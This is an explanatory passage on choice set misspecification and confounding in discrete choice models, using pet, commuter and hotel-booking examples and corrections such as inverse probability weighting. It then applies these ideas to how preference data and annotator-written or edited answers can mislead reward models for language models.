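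Missing a feature is different from missing an option. The shopper never considered the dull pack of peanuts, whereas an annotator who overlooks a wrong dose of medicine has considered both answers. The two errors also tend to distort the data in opposite directions. The shopper buys the flashy pack every time, which looks like a strong preference. Annotators who can't tell two answers apart pick each about half the time, which looks like indifference, unless they fall back on a default such as length. Correcting $C_R$ solves the problem for the shopper but not for the annotators, because both answers belong in their choice set.

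The analogy is much closer when an annotator reads only the first answer and picks it. The screen shows two answers, but the annotator's consideration set contains only one. A log of the screen records which options were available, but the developer still has to assume that the annotator considered both.

### When the chooser affects which options appear

Inferences about what people in general prefer can be wrong even with an exact record of the options each person considered. Tomlinson, Ugander and Benson (2021), in *Choice Set Confounding in Discrete Choice*, study data in which people with different preferences see different options. For example, a film website shows romances mostly to people who like romances.

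In their toy example about pets, cat people pick a dog a quarter of the time and dog people three quarters of the time, whether or not a fish is also on offer. Dog people are three times as common as cat people and more likely to be offered the fish. The table applies these proportions to 1,600 people.

| Options shown | Cat people | Dog people | Share who pick a dog |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cat, dog | 300 | 300 | 50% |
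| Cat, dog, fish | 100 | 900 | 70% |

Across the whole population, 62.5 per cent would pick a dog from either set, so the fish only appears to make dogs more attractive. The error comes from treating the people in the two rows as interchangeable. It isn't choice set misspecification, because every choice set in the data is correct. The error would disappear if everyone had the same preferences or if the options shown didn't depend on the person.

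Tomlinson and colleagues found a similar pattern in a survey of commuters in San Francisco. Of those who could drive alone, share a car or take public transport, 72 per cent drove alone, compared with 83 per cent of those who could also cycle. Adding an option can't raise the share of people who choose an existing one if everyone follows the Boltzmann formula and the options don't depend on the person.

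Earlier researchers had treated such patterns as context effects, in which one option changes how attractive another seems. Models with context effects fit the data better, but the improvement was no longer significant once the models included commuters' personal characteristics ($p = 0.08$ for trips to work and 0.36 for shopping). This favours confounding as the explanation, though a non-significant result can't rule out context effects.

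The analysts who prepared the data partly guessed the commuters' choice sets. They counted walking as an option for anyone within four miles, and driving for anyone with a licence and a car in the household. Some commuters probably never considered one of these options, so the data may contain both confounding and ordinary choice set errors.

If researchers know enough about each person, they can correct the confounding in two ways. One is inverse probability weighting, which works as it does for website clicks, except that it divides each observation by the probability that a person of that kind would see that set. In the pet example, cat people see the two-animal set with probability 3/4 and dog people with probability 1/4, so the 300 cat people in the first row count as 400 and the 300 dog people as 1,200. With these weights, the share who pick a dog is the correct 62.5 per cent. The method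 requires that the recorded characteristics explain who sees what, and that every kind of person has some chance of seeing every set.

The alternative is regression, which includes the characteristics in the reward function, so cat people and dog people get different estimates. This requires the characteristics to capture everything that matters about people's preferences. Tomlinson and colleagues also combine the two methods, which protects against either one failing but makes the estimates noisier.

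They applied weighting to hotel bookings on Expedia, and price then seemed to matter much less to customers. Their explanation is that the website already shows hotels of the right location and quality, so customers choose among them by price. If the hotels were listed at random, location and quality would matter more. They had no bookings from random lists to check this against.

When there is no information about the people choosing, the options they saw can serve as a clue to their preferences. Tomlinson and colleagues grouped online shoppers by the items they had viewed and fitted a separate model to each group. These models described purchases better than a standard method that finds groups from the purchases alone. But the approach can't make predictions about new shoppers. The researchers also prove that without information about the choosers, nobody can tell confounding from real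 context effects.

Preference data for language models can have this problem because users often judge answers to prompts they wrote themselves. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar give the example of medical experts who ask specialised questions and like the jargon-filled answers they receive. A reward model may then learn that jargon is good in answers to medical questions, including questions from patients.

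They simulated this with a public dataset in which some annotators judged helpfulness and others judged harmlessness, each with different kinds of prompt. They used artificial labels for the judgements each group would have made on the other group's prompts. When the annotator's aim completely determined the kind of prompt, all three reward models they tested predicted fewer than 55 per cent of these cross-group judgements correctly (random guessing would get 50 per cent). Accuracy improved when the training data included some prompts of the other kind. The reward models also had a label for each annotator's aim, which developers of real systems usually lack.

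Even without confounding, the pairs people are shown may not vary enough. In another of their simulations, truthful answers in the training data also tended to follow instructions well, with a correlation of 0.6. The reward model was right on 67.8 per cent of new pairs with the same pattern, but on only 59.7 per cent of pairs with the pattern reversed.

### Answers that annotators write or edit

Developers also train language models on answers that annotators write themselves. Here the choice set is implicit again, because the annotator could have written many other answers. None of the studies above varied what annotators could write, so what follows is inference from the work on robots and consumers.

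If the language model imitates the written answers, nobody has to specify a choice set, but the model may also reproduce the annotators' limitations. The choice set matters when a developer treats the written answer as evidence of what the annotator wants. Suppose an annotator has ten minutes and writes three paragraphs. If the assumed choice set includes a thorough two-page answer that would have taken an hour, the machine will infer that the annotator prefers short answers. As in the coffee cup problem, the person's best attempt falls short of what they wanted.

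Jonnavittula and Losey's remedy might also work for written answers. A developer could compare the answer with hastier versions that the annotator could almost certainly have produced, such as a draft with a step missing. This would go wrong if the annotator had left the step out on purpose.

Editing seems to offer a safer comparison. An annotator who changes a language model's answer could have left it alone, so the change is some evidence that they prefer the new version. Text they leave unchanged is much harder to interpret, because they may have lacked the time or knowledge to improve it.

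Suppose an annotator leaves a factual error in place. The machine starts with even odds that the annotator either minds such errors, so that correcting this one is worth 3, or doesn't care. With $\beta = 1$, if the machine assumes the annotator could have corrected the error, the probability that they mind falls to 9 per cent. If it assumes they had only a one-in-five chance of recognising the error, the probability is 47 per cent, so the machine rightly learns almost nothing.

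If a developer collects only the edited answers, the edited version wins every comparison. This breaks the rule that McFadden's method requires, because an annotator who kept the original wouldn't have produced a pair. A reward model trained on such pairs could learn to favour whatever edits usually add, such as extra length.

Another way to learn from written answers is to show them to a second annotator alongside answers from other people or from a language model. This makes the choice set explicit again, and the annotator may recognise the best answer even if they couldn't have written it. But it only helps if they can see why that answer is better.
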